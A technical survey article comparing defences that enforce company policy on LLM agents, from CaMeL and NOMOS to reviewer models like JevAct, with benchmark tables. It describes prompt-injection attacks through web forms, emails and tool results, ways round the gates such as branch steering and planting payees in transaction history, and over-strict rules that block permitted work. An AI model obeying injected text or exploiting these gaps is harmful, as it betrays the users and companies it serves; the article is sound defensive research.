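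Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that compliance with such gates doesn't decline as the model's context grows. If a task has m gates and each judgement fails with probability δ, the compliance rate is (1 − δ)^m, which contains no term for context length. Their claim that compliance is always 100% holds only if δ is zero. With a 1% failure rate and 50 gates, it would be about 61%. A validator can also accept poor work, and they acknowledge that a gate can force an agent to open the right file but can't make it understand the code.

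### A coordinator that executes the policy

StateGate leaves the agent free within each phase. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a bank's research team, goes further by breaking the whole procedure into small tasks and using ordinary code to choose the next one. A model drafts a graph of these tasks from a written policy, people review the graph, and the team freezes it before the first case arrives. Each node is one bounded task with the relevant part of the policy, the necessary tools and a fixed answer format.

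During a case, a program called the coordinator gives the model a node, checks the answer against the format, stores any new facts in a shared memory, and moves to a permitted next node. Where the graph branches, the model can choose only among the declared outcomes. In a version for contacts, the model might have to judge at one node whether two records describe the same customer, with "same", "different" and "unsure" as the only accepted answers. The code would determine what follows from each answer.

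The coordinator resembles the control loop in ArbiterOS, but STAGE's performance has been measured. Luo and colleagues tested it on five workflows (referral abuse, retail service, telecom support, card disputes and payslip fraud) against a single agent that used the same model and had the complete policy in its prompt. Their main measure was pass^3, the share of cases that an agent solved in all three runs. STAGE raised this share in all 18 combinations of workflow and model, by between 7.5 and 66 percentage points. The largest gain was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on card disputes, from 24% to 90%.

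Two further tests on telecom support and card disputes kept the graph but removed one feature at a time. When every node received the complete policy instead of only its own part, pass^3 fell by between 22.5 and 74 points. When the model could choose the next node, pass^3 fell by between 12 and 56 points. Both features therefore help, at least for the relatively cheap models tested.

The results were most troubling in the longest card disputes. The single agent reached the correct outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, but it never completed all the required steps. STAGE completed them all in 70% to 91% of runs. A bank that audited only outcomes would have thought its single agent was mostly following the procedure.

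STAGE usually costs more to run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cost between 5 and 14 times as much as the single agent, though in the card disputes this meant 21 cents a case instead of 4. With Gemma 4, it cost between 0.8 and 1.3 times as much.

The more serious worry is that the graph could misstate the policy, because the coordinator would then enforce the mistake in every case. Luo and colleagues don't report how much work it takes to write a graph or to update one when the policy changes, and outsiders can't rerun the banking tests because the cases are private. The approach also needs a procedure written in advance. A bank has one for card disputes, but a general-purpose agent will receive many requests for which no graph exists.

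### A program written from the request alone

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which makes a new plan for each request and then prevents anything the agent reads from changing that plan. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It reads no outside content.
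2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

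The stranger used the company's web form to plant an instruction to export all contacts. The quarantined model may be misled by it, but it can't add an export to the program. At worst, it can return a false value, such as the stranger's address in place of the customer's. The label shows that the address came from a web form, so a policy can block anything from being sent there.

The labels also solve the problem of the birthday greeting. CaMeL attaches them to individual values rather than to the whole run, so it can allow the agent to send the greeting after reading the contract notes, as long as the greeting contains nothing from them.

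Outside content still has some influence over the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, describes "branch steering", where untrusted data determines which branch of the plan runs. Suppose the program archives any customer whose notes say the business has closed. A competitor could falsely report a closure through the web form, and the agent would archive a customer that is still in business without departing from the plan.

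The static verifier from *CaMeLoT* can do many of CaMeL's checks before the program starts. Nikolaou and colleagues fully reproduced the security conditions of 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, a test set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They also ran both systems on its 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both systems refused to run 17 others, and in 22 cases both ran a plan that failed to do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably fix some of those 22 failures, but not the refusals that follow from the policies.

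Settling on a program before running it can also raise the success rate. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to websites in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, with an agent called Baya. Websites don't come with a list of tools, so they built one by hand for each site, describing what each operation needs and does. Baya's model writes a Python program from the user's request and this list, tests it against made-up responses, and only then runs it on the live site.

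Tested with three models on 581 tasks across a code repository, a shop, the shop's admin pages and a forum, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks on average. A ReAct agent with the same list of operations completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. In a separate test, injected instructions never influenced Baya's actions, but they influenced those of the ReAct agent with the list of operations in 16.2% of cases. Attacks on that agent achieved their final goal in 5.6% of cases or fewer for every model and site.

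An earlier version of Baya, which wrote its plan as a structured list of operations, averaged 66.9% across the four sites with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Writing the plan as a Python program raised the average to 82.4%. Chow and colleagues attribute the improvement to tasks such as paging through results and ranking them, which are awkward to express as a list.

Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, while the better-equipped ReAct agent took 87 seconds and cost $0.34. Baya also didn't always do better. With GPT-5.6 Luna, that ReAct agent outperformed it on both the shop and its admin pages. Reordering an item takes one click on the website, but Baya's program had to rebuild the whole order from smaller operations.

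### What a fixed plan costs

Baya was tested on tasks that suit it. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, the benchmark their test is based on, in which 81% of tasks needed only a fixed program. The other 19% also needed a model to interpret text during the run, for instance to summarise reviews. No task required the agent to take new instructions from what it read.

Real requests sometimes can't be planned until the agent has read untrusted data. If a manager types "go through the contact notes and do whatever the customers asked for", no one can write the program before reading the notes. A better planner won't help, because the agent has to follow instructions in text that the design treats as untrusted.

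Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this dynamic planning, so a defence can score well on AgentDojo by sticking to its first plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all need dynamic planning, in which the agent encounters helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without any defence. With CaMeL, neither GPT-4o nor the other three models in the main comparison completed any.

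The zero may exaggerate the problem, because some of the failures could come from missing policies rather than the fixed program. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of its runs on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools. Li and colleagues blame the fixed program, however, and their explanation fits tasks whose steps become known only during execution.

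*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can predict, such as a browser that is already open or a banner that covers the page. Its programs averaged about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with 4 and 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. Even with this planning, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models.

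### Replanning within limits

A design between a fixed program and a free agent can let the plan change under supervision. Baya does this in a small way. If its program fails on the live site, the model may rewrite it up to three times, but it receives only the old program and an error message. The message may state that a quantity is missing, but it must not include a review, a username or anything else from the site, since an attacker could use that text to reach the planner. Chow and colleagues assume that the hand-built operations follow this rule, so a single error message that breaks it could undo the protection.

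Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, allow more. Their system keeps a list of verified facts about the current task and a set of rules about which facts each kind of action requires. For a proposed action x, the missing facts are

M = Req(x) \ State

that is, the required facts that are not yet on the list. SecureGARD forbids the action if it goes beyond what the user's request authorises. If the action is within those limits but M is not empty, it has to wait. If M is empty, it is ready to run. A waiting action gives the planner a chance to propose another step that would supply the missing fact, and this new step has to pass the same test.

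Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants to send a payroll file to Dora. An injected email supplies an attacker's address and claims that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD delays the send because a claim in an email doesn't count as a verified fact. The planner looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, and SecureGARD then forbids the original call. An agent with a yes-or-no gate would have had to send the file or give up at the first step.

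They ran several defences on both benchmarks. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT also starts from a plan but adds a validator that can adapt to events during the task.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 27.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
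| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 2.3% | 18.3% | 3.1% |
| SecureGARD | 58.8% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, SecureGARD loses much less task completion than CaMeL does, partly because the agent can recover by replanning under the same checks. When Xiong and colleagues switched off recovery, task completion fell by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and by 9.8 under attack. The share of successful attacks was zero with or without it.

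Results on AgentDyn are less encouraging. SecureGARD completes 20% of tasks, less than half as many as the undefended agent. With the stronger Qwen3.8-Flash, it completes 27%, compared with 73% for the undefended agent. A company whose work resembles AgentDyn's tasks would lose most of the agent's value under any of these three defences.

SecureGARD's zeros also owe more to its screening of tool results for suspicious content than to its three-way decision. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo. In 421 of them, the screening altered at least one tool result before the planner read it. The planner proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. The gate rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs, but the system carried out at least one in 26 runs. None of these actions happened to complete the attack, though a more persistent attacker might have succeeded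 in some of those 26 runs.

When a task turns out to need more than its program covers, Chow and colleagues suggest a different kind of replanning, in which the agent stops, tells the user what it found, and waits for an updated request before writing a new program. In the contacts task, it might tell the manager that 14 customers had asked for changes in their notes, and list them. This takes the manager's time, but any new instructions then come from the manager rather than from whoever filled in the web form.

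## Turning a written policy into checks on tool calls

Companies write their policies for people. A contacts policy might read, "Confirm with the account manager before changing a customer's record." To enforce that rule, a gate needs the names of the tools that change records and an automated way to check whether the manager confirmed.

### Rules by hand and guard code by machine

The most direct method is for an engineer to write the rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens next). In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to have the user inspect the transfer. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a different action, or prompt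 the model to examine its plan.

Such rules are easy to read and take only milliseconds to apply. In tests on agents that run code, they stopped over 90% of unsafe actions. But someone has to write each rule, along with the code that decides who counts as a family member. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules for agents that control robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

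*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more automated method. This research is the basis for ToolGuard, which generates code that CUGA can attach to a Tool Guide. A model matches each part of the policy to the tools it governs, then invents examples of calls that follow or break the policy. It turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool. If a function fails a test, the model rewrites it, up to a set number of tries.

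The tests come from the same reading of the policy as the code, so code based on a misreading can still pass them. To measure this, Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand and used them only for scoring. The best guards passed an average of 82% of these tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. One cause is that the model misses parts of the policy. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and its overall accuracy dropped when the document also contained irrelevant rules.

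The guards still helped. In 22 simulated airline tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids, they raised the share that the agent got right in all ten attempts from 23% to 50%. Repeating the policy to the model before each action raised it only to 27%.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) states that the guards have no access to the chat history, which would prevent them from checking whether a customer confirmed a booking. But Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among a guard's inputs, so this may be a limit of the released code rather than the design. A company can check whether its guards have access by reading the generated code, which Langflow saves in a project folder and can reuse without regenerating it.

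### NOMOS, pass by pass

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often the rules a model extracts from a policy are defective. Their compiler outputs each rule as data rather than code, with a type, a list of tools, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from.

Each rule is either a prohibition, which blocks its tools while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks them until a condition holds. If the gate lacks the fact it needs, a precondition keeps blocking but a prohibition lets the call through. The compiler therefore uses preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

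Each condition, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed", comes from a fixed list. People write this list once for each domain, and there are 34 conditions in total across airline, retail and telecom. For each condition, they also record which tools can satisfy it and which values in a call it depends on. The compiler then works in four passes.

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
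2. **Extract.** A model matches each clause to a condition and a set of tools. It can only complete the phrase "block when", and code then works out the rule's type. In an earlier version the model had more freedom, and some of its rules blocked exactly what the policy allowed. This pass runs five times, and only rules that appear in a majority of the runs survive.
3. **Resolve.** Code compares each candidate rule with the tools' descriptions and the two tables that people prepared. It repairs the candidate or rejects it.
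4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules, with their source sentences and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." From this, the model extracts a rule that prohibits calling the tool that changes flights if the cabin is basic economy. The resolve pass confirms that this condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that a call to it includes the reservation number needed to look up the cabin.

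The gate repeats most of these checks whenever it loads rules, so it can also catch mistakes in hand-edited rules. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls. After that, the gate needs no model and takes about three microseconds per decision.

### Rules that could never work

One clause in the retail policy amounts to "authenticate the user before any action". The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent authenticates customers by looking them up, either by email or by name and postcode. The rule blocked both lookups, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The resolve pass removed the two lookups from the rule and left the other tools blocked until authentication.

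The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes the booking database. The model also applied this requirement to eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to give approval before the agent could check whether a flight was on time. In the CRM, the same mistake would make the sales manager approve every search for duplicates.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
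|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on a value that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Many candidate rules were repeats from the five extraction runs. The compiler merged the repeats and dropped the rare candidates, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate extraction with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

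The model that extracted these rules was fairly small, but a frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate airline rules depended on a value the tool didn't take. Another rule blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent authenticated the customer, which no airline tool can do.

Other defects make a rule too weak. If a prohibition depends on a value that the tool doesn't take, it never blocks anything because its condition is never true. This happened when Yu and colleagues compiled a policy for a simulated Slack workspace. Some rules depended on a value named "recipient" that the calls didn't have, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through the tools those rules should have covered. An extra check on the names of the values found the problem, and a broader condition fixed it.

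The checks examine rules one at a time, so they miss a pair of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. They also can't detect when a rule departs from the policy's meaning. The basic economy rule passed every check, but another clause of the policy lets basic economy customers change their cabin while keeping their flights, and the agent uses the same tool for that. Yu and colleagues audited a sample of refusals and found four cabin changes that this rule had wrongly blocked.

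### Which facts count

To enforce a rule that requires confirmation, the gate needs reliable evidence that someone confirmed. NOMOS accepts facts only from the fields in real tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores anything the agent claims. Otherwise, an injected email could state that the user had approved a transfer, the agent might repeat this, and the gate would treat it as an approval.

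The gate also allows only one change per confirmation. In one airline run, a customer approved a booking, but a formatting error made the call fail. The agent retried without asking again, so the gate blocked the second call, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend the rule because an agent that retries on its own can drift from what the customer approved. That concern is fair, but in this run the customer didn't get a booking they had approved.

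Tool results can also lead the gate to allow calls it should block. One of the banking rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, but Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the user a small payment. The contacts agent would have the same weakness if it could email any address stored in the CRM, because the company's web form lets strangers add their own addresses.

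### Replaying old runs

A rule can pass every structural check and still block the wrong calls. Yu and colleagues look for such rules by replaying recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. In the runs where the agent completed its task, they count how many calls each rule would have refused. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool, they flag that rule-tool pair for repair.

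The method caught a serious error in a rule compiled from a telecom policy. Under the policy, the agent must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition guarded the tool that reconnects a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would therefore have removed a useful protection.

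The replay flagged none of the final airline or retail rules. One of them would have refused five of six bookings, mostly because the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation. A successful run can still contain a call that breaks the policy, so a high refusal rate is only a reason for someone to investigate. The replay also missed the overly broad basic economy rule. A company needs recordings of its agent at work before it can use the method.

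### Results in customer service

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They wrote a separate set of 27 rules by hand to count violations, so that they would not be judging the gate by its own rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
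| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks solved per attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The rates without a gate depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation clause. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduces them, to 2.6% and 5.3%.

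The retail result is the more convincing of the two. With the gate, the agent made nearly as many changes as before but broke the policy far less often, and the small drop in solved tasks is within the noise. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the gate didn't enforce because the compiler had never turned them into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund can go. The compiler found rules in only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections.

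On the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. Yu and colleagues explain that most violations on these tasks also leave the database in the wrong final state. Another likely reason is that an agent can pass many airline tasks by doing nothing. In an earlier version of this test, 22 of the 50 airline tasks are the forbidden requests that Zwerdling and colleagues used. When Yu and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B with the gate, it made only 28 changes in 250 runs but solved 46.8% of the tasks, up from 22.8%. A real airline shouldn't expect the same improvement, because its customers mostly ask for things they are allowed to have.

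The 10 compiled airline rules did about as well as 16 rules written by hand, and slightly better on single attempts. Outsiders can inspect all the compiled rules, but they can't rerun the compiler or the gate because Yu and colleagues have not released either.

### Prompt injection, and the price for harmless tasks

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection on AgentDojo. The benchmark doesn't include a written policy, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas.

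| Area | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In all four areas, the main rules block actions aimed at a person, channel, address or file that the user didn't name. This works well in banking, where users usually name the payee or have paid them before. But a Slack user may want the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, as an attacker would also want it to do. The gate blocks the link in both cases because it has no way to distinguish them.

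How often such a gate would interfere with the contacts task depends on the manager's request. It would rarely interfere if the manager names the customers to update. But if the manager types "tidy up our customer contacts", the agent has to find the duplicates itself, and the gate would block nearly every merge.

In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the injected text led the agent to send money to someone in the user's transaction history. The benchmark's count of successful banking attacks is still zero because the attacker gained nothing, but the user lost money on payments they had never requested.

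### A policy written from the request

NOMOS compiles a single policy for all tasks, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) creates one for each request. A model reads the user's request and lists the calls the task should need, with limits on their argument values. As in CaMeL, the model does this before the agent reads any outside content. The gate then blocks any call that isn't on the list.

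The agent may learn something along the way that should change the policy, so the model can propose updates. Outside content can influence these updates. To limit the damage, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other update needs approval. Suppose the stranger's note in the CRM convinces the model that the contacts agent should be able to export the database. The solver would recognise this as a new permission and hold the update.

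With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so a person would rarely need to step in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that injected text in a tool result could cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver detects such updates, but someone still has to reject them. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved all of these updates to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded.

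Yu and colleagues ran Progent and their own gate on the same banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as both the agent and Progent's policy writer.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved just two user requests, one to pay a bill the same way as last month and the other to pay the bill in a certain file. Neither request includes an account number, so a policy based on the request has to allow any recipient, including the attacker.

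The banking policy behind the NOMOS rules allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. This rule applies however the user words the request, so the gate blocked every payment to the attacker. It also blocked the real payment for the bill in the file, because the biller's account number appeared only in that file. The gate applied the policy correctly, but the policy didn't allow the payment the user wanted.

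The comparison somewhat favours NOMOS. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after an earlier version blocked too many harmless tasks. They also used a small model to write Progent's policies. Shi and colleagues found that attack success ranged from 1% to just under 5%, depending on the model. A better model would probably narrow the gap, but it still couldn't find an account number that isn't in the request.

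A company can combine the two approaches, because Progent can apply fixed rules before the ones it generates. A bank, for example, could write its limit on recipients as a fixed rule and let the model restrict everything else to suit the task. The test didn't include this combination.

### Proving that the code matches the rule

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof that covers every case. A model writes the policy as a Python function, together with a contract for it. In the usual notation, the contract is

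{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if C_pre is true when the policy code p starts, C_post will be true when it finishes. For the contacts agent, C_post might state that the function returns "deny" whenever a call deletes more than five contacts without approval. A verification program tries to prove the contract. If it fails, the model uses the error to correct the code or the contract.

The proof shows only that the code fulfils the contract. A model also wrote the contract, so a person has to check that it matches what the company meant. When the agent runs, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's inputs. If that model enters four deletions instead of 212, the function will return the wrong answer even though its code fulfils the contract.

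VeriGuard stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, with all four models tested. The proof may have contributed little to this result, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of the system one by one, attack success fell to zero before they added the proof. A simpler defence, in which a model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks (40% instead of 63% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). The benchmark may be too easy to show what a proof adds.

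The same study compared ways to respond to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks, but the agent completed no tasks. Explaining the violation to the agent without blocking anything let it complete 62% of its tasks, but 12% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call and explaining why worked best. Almost no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed about 63% of its tasks.

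### Letting a model supply the facts or apply the rules

NOMOS can use only the conditions that people have written code for. Some facts are hard to determine with code, such as whether an address in a call came from the user or from an email that the agent read. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for these facts. Code fills in whatever it can, such as whether an approval is still outstanding, and the model fills in the rest by choosing from a fixed set of answers. Fixed rules, not the model, then allow or deny the call.

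A model also drafts the rules, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and past attacks. Before the company deploys them, a solver looks for any combination of facts r and decision v for which

P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

is true, meaning that the policy P would produce a decision that breaks a safety requirement A. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. As with VeriGuard, this guarantee doesn't extend to the facts themselves. If an injection convinces the model that the attacker's address came from the user, the rules will work from a false fact.

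ActGov did well on AgentDyn, where the agent has to follow instructions it finds along the way. A DeepSeek V4 Pro agent completed 60% of harmless tasks with ActGov, compared with 77% with no defense, 22% with Progent and none with CaMeL. With ActGov, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against any of the four models tested.

ActGov had an advantage in this comparison, though. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write its rules using half of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, and people reviewed the results. They then tested all the systems on the other half, which may have included some of the same user tasks. When they used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, ActGov completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks. The rules still stopped every attack, but mainly by blocking almost everything unfamiliar. A company would have to develop new rules for its own tools and tasks.

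ShieldAgent gives a model a larger role. According to Yu and colleagues, it extracts rules from policy documents and assigns them probabilities, and a model reasons over them while the agent works. This should help with rules that need interpretation, such as one that allows refunds only for serious complaints. But the decision again depends on a model's judgement, which may vary between runs and which an attacker may be able to influence.

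### What a rule on a tool call can't express

Some limits disappear if the gate records what the agent has read, as path policies do. For example, one policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets the agent read any file but blocks an outgoing email if both sensitive data and untrusted input have reached the agent.

Better records don't help when the agent never makes a call that the policy requires, such as a refund, because the gate then has nothing to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To address it, *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns the policy into a graph of required steps, much as STAGE does, and guides the agent through them. On average, this raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all four attempts by 20 percentage points.

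A rule on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. In the travel tests, four of the five attacks that got past NOMOS made the agent recommend a particular place to visit, which takes no tool call. The gate can also enforce only part of the confirmation clause, which requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. The gate can find the customer's "yes", but Yu and colleagues left the listing requirement out of their rules because a program can't reliably check it.

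A rule also cannot stop an agent from making a bad choice among permitted options. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. The purchase complies with every rule because the user asked the agent to buy that kind of product and the price is within the limit.

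## Using a second model to review actions

Suppose the contacts agent finds 212 inactive customers and asks the sales manager whether to remove them. The manager replies, "Yes, get rid of the obvious ones," and the agent proposes to delete all 212. A gate that only looks for the user's "yes" would allow the call. A check has to compare the call with the full exchange to detect that the manager approved only some of the deletions.

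A reviewer model, separate from the agent, can allow or refuse the actions the agent proposes. Three systems published in 2026 differ greatly in how much they let this model decide. In JevAct, the model answers narrow questions and fixed rules combine the answers. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, the model itself judges whether the user authorised the action.

### JevAct: fixed questions and a confident "no"

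*Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026) describes JevAct. Bandara and colleagues' study of rules in the prompt has the same main title but describes a different system. The JevAct paper's corresponding author, Segev Shlomov, is also the first author of the paper on CUGA's policies.

Before the agent starts serving customers, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the company's policy into a list of yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a function in ordinary code for each state-changing tool. The code handles dates, amounts and counts, which the reviewer model is bad at. The questions cover facts found only in the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. Each step of the agent's work then goes as follows.

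1. The agent's model proposes a message, which may contain tool calls.
2. If the message contains a state-changing call, JevAct checks it. It also checks messages that hand the customer to a person or give up. Everything else goes ahead.
3. For a state-changing call, the code compares the call's values with earlier tool results and lists any violations that the records prove.
4. A model called Kev answers the questions about the conversation.
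5. If the code found a violation, or the answers don't satisfy the rule, JevAct discards the proposal and tells the agent what was wrong.

Kev is a decision model, which means that it writes no text. It reads a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each one. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when Kev is confident, with

P(yes) ≤ 0.05

and counts every other answer as "yes". On the contacts task, one question might be whether the manager asked to delete these particular customers. If Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 0.03, JevAct flags the call. At 0.20 the call passes, although Kev thinks it four times as likely that the manager never asked.

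The rule matters because an action may need to meet only one of a policy's conditions. The airline policy, for example, allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours or a business-class ticket. A check that required a "yes" to every question would refuse nearly all cancellations.

JevAct's developers also drop any question that seems unreliable because Kev confidently finds a violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. They assume that real violations are rare. This filter removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The assumption is risky, because the agent in Yu and colleagues' airline tests broke the policy in at least a third of its changes when it had no gate. For an agent like that, the filter could remove the questions that the agent fails most often.

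The results below give pass^3 (success in all three runs) for the six models that ran on both sets of simulated customer service tasks.

| Agent's model | Telecom, without JevAct | Telecom, with JevAct | Airline, without JevAct | Airline, with JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 72% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% | 34.2% | 48% | 44% |
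| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% | 51.8% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% | 81.6% | 74% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68% | 66% |

Two more models ran only on Telecom and also improved there. The average gain across all eight was 16.9 percentage points. On Airline, four models improved and two got worse. Airline has only 50 tasks, so one task moves the score by two points.

The Telecom gains are impressive, but they provide little evidence about unauthorised actions. In those tasks, the agent talks a customer through repairing a phone connection, and its main failure is giving up and handing the customer off too early. JevAct has a separate check for this. Kev compares the conversation with a checklist of troubleshooting steps and flags the hand-off if a required step is still open. That check probably explains most of the gain. The gain also depends on the simulated customer. When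 gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points, which is within the noise.

Airline is the better test of the check on state-changing calls. JevAct's developers ran each task once with different parts switched on, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. It solved 50% of tasks without JevAct, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. When every change was flagged once without being checked, it still solved 50%. But with gpt-oss-120b, random flags raised pass^3 as much as real ones did, so that agent seems to have benefited from a second attempt regardless of what prompted it.

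A replay of 260 labelled airline calls tested Kev more directly. Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. The 5% threshold therefore limits wrongful refusals as intended, but misses about two thirds of the incorrect calls. Flagging calls more readily wouldn't catch all of them, because 42 of the 101 broke none of the policy rules that the compiled questions encode. An agent can, for example, book the wrong flight for a customer without breaking any policy.

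Kev is also cheaper. As the reviewer for GPT-4.1 on Airline, it cost an estimated $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and the agent did at least as well with Kev.

### Auto mode: a fast filter, then reasoning

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most commands and edits. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of those decisions to a model. As Anthropic describes it, a proposed action passes through three tiers.

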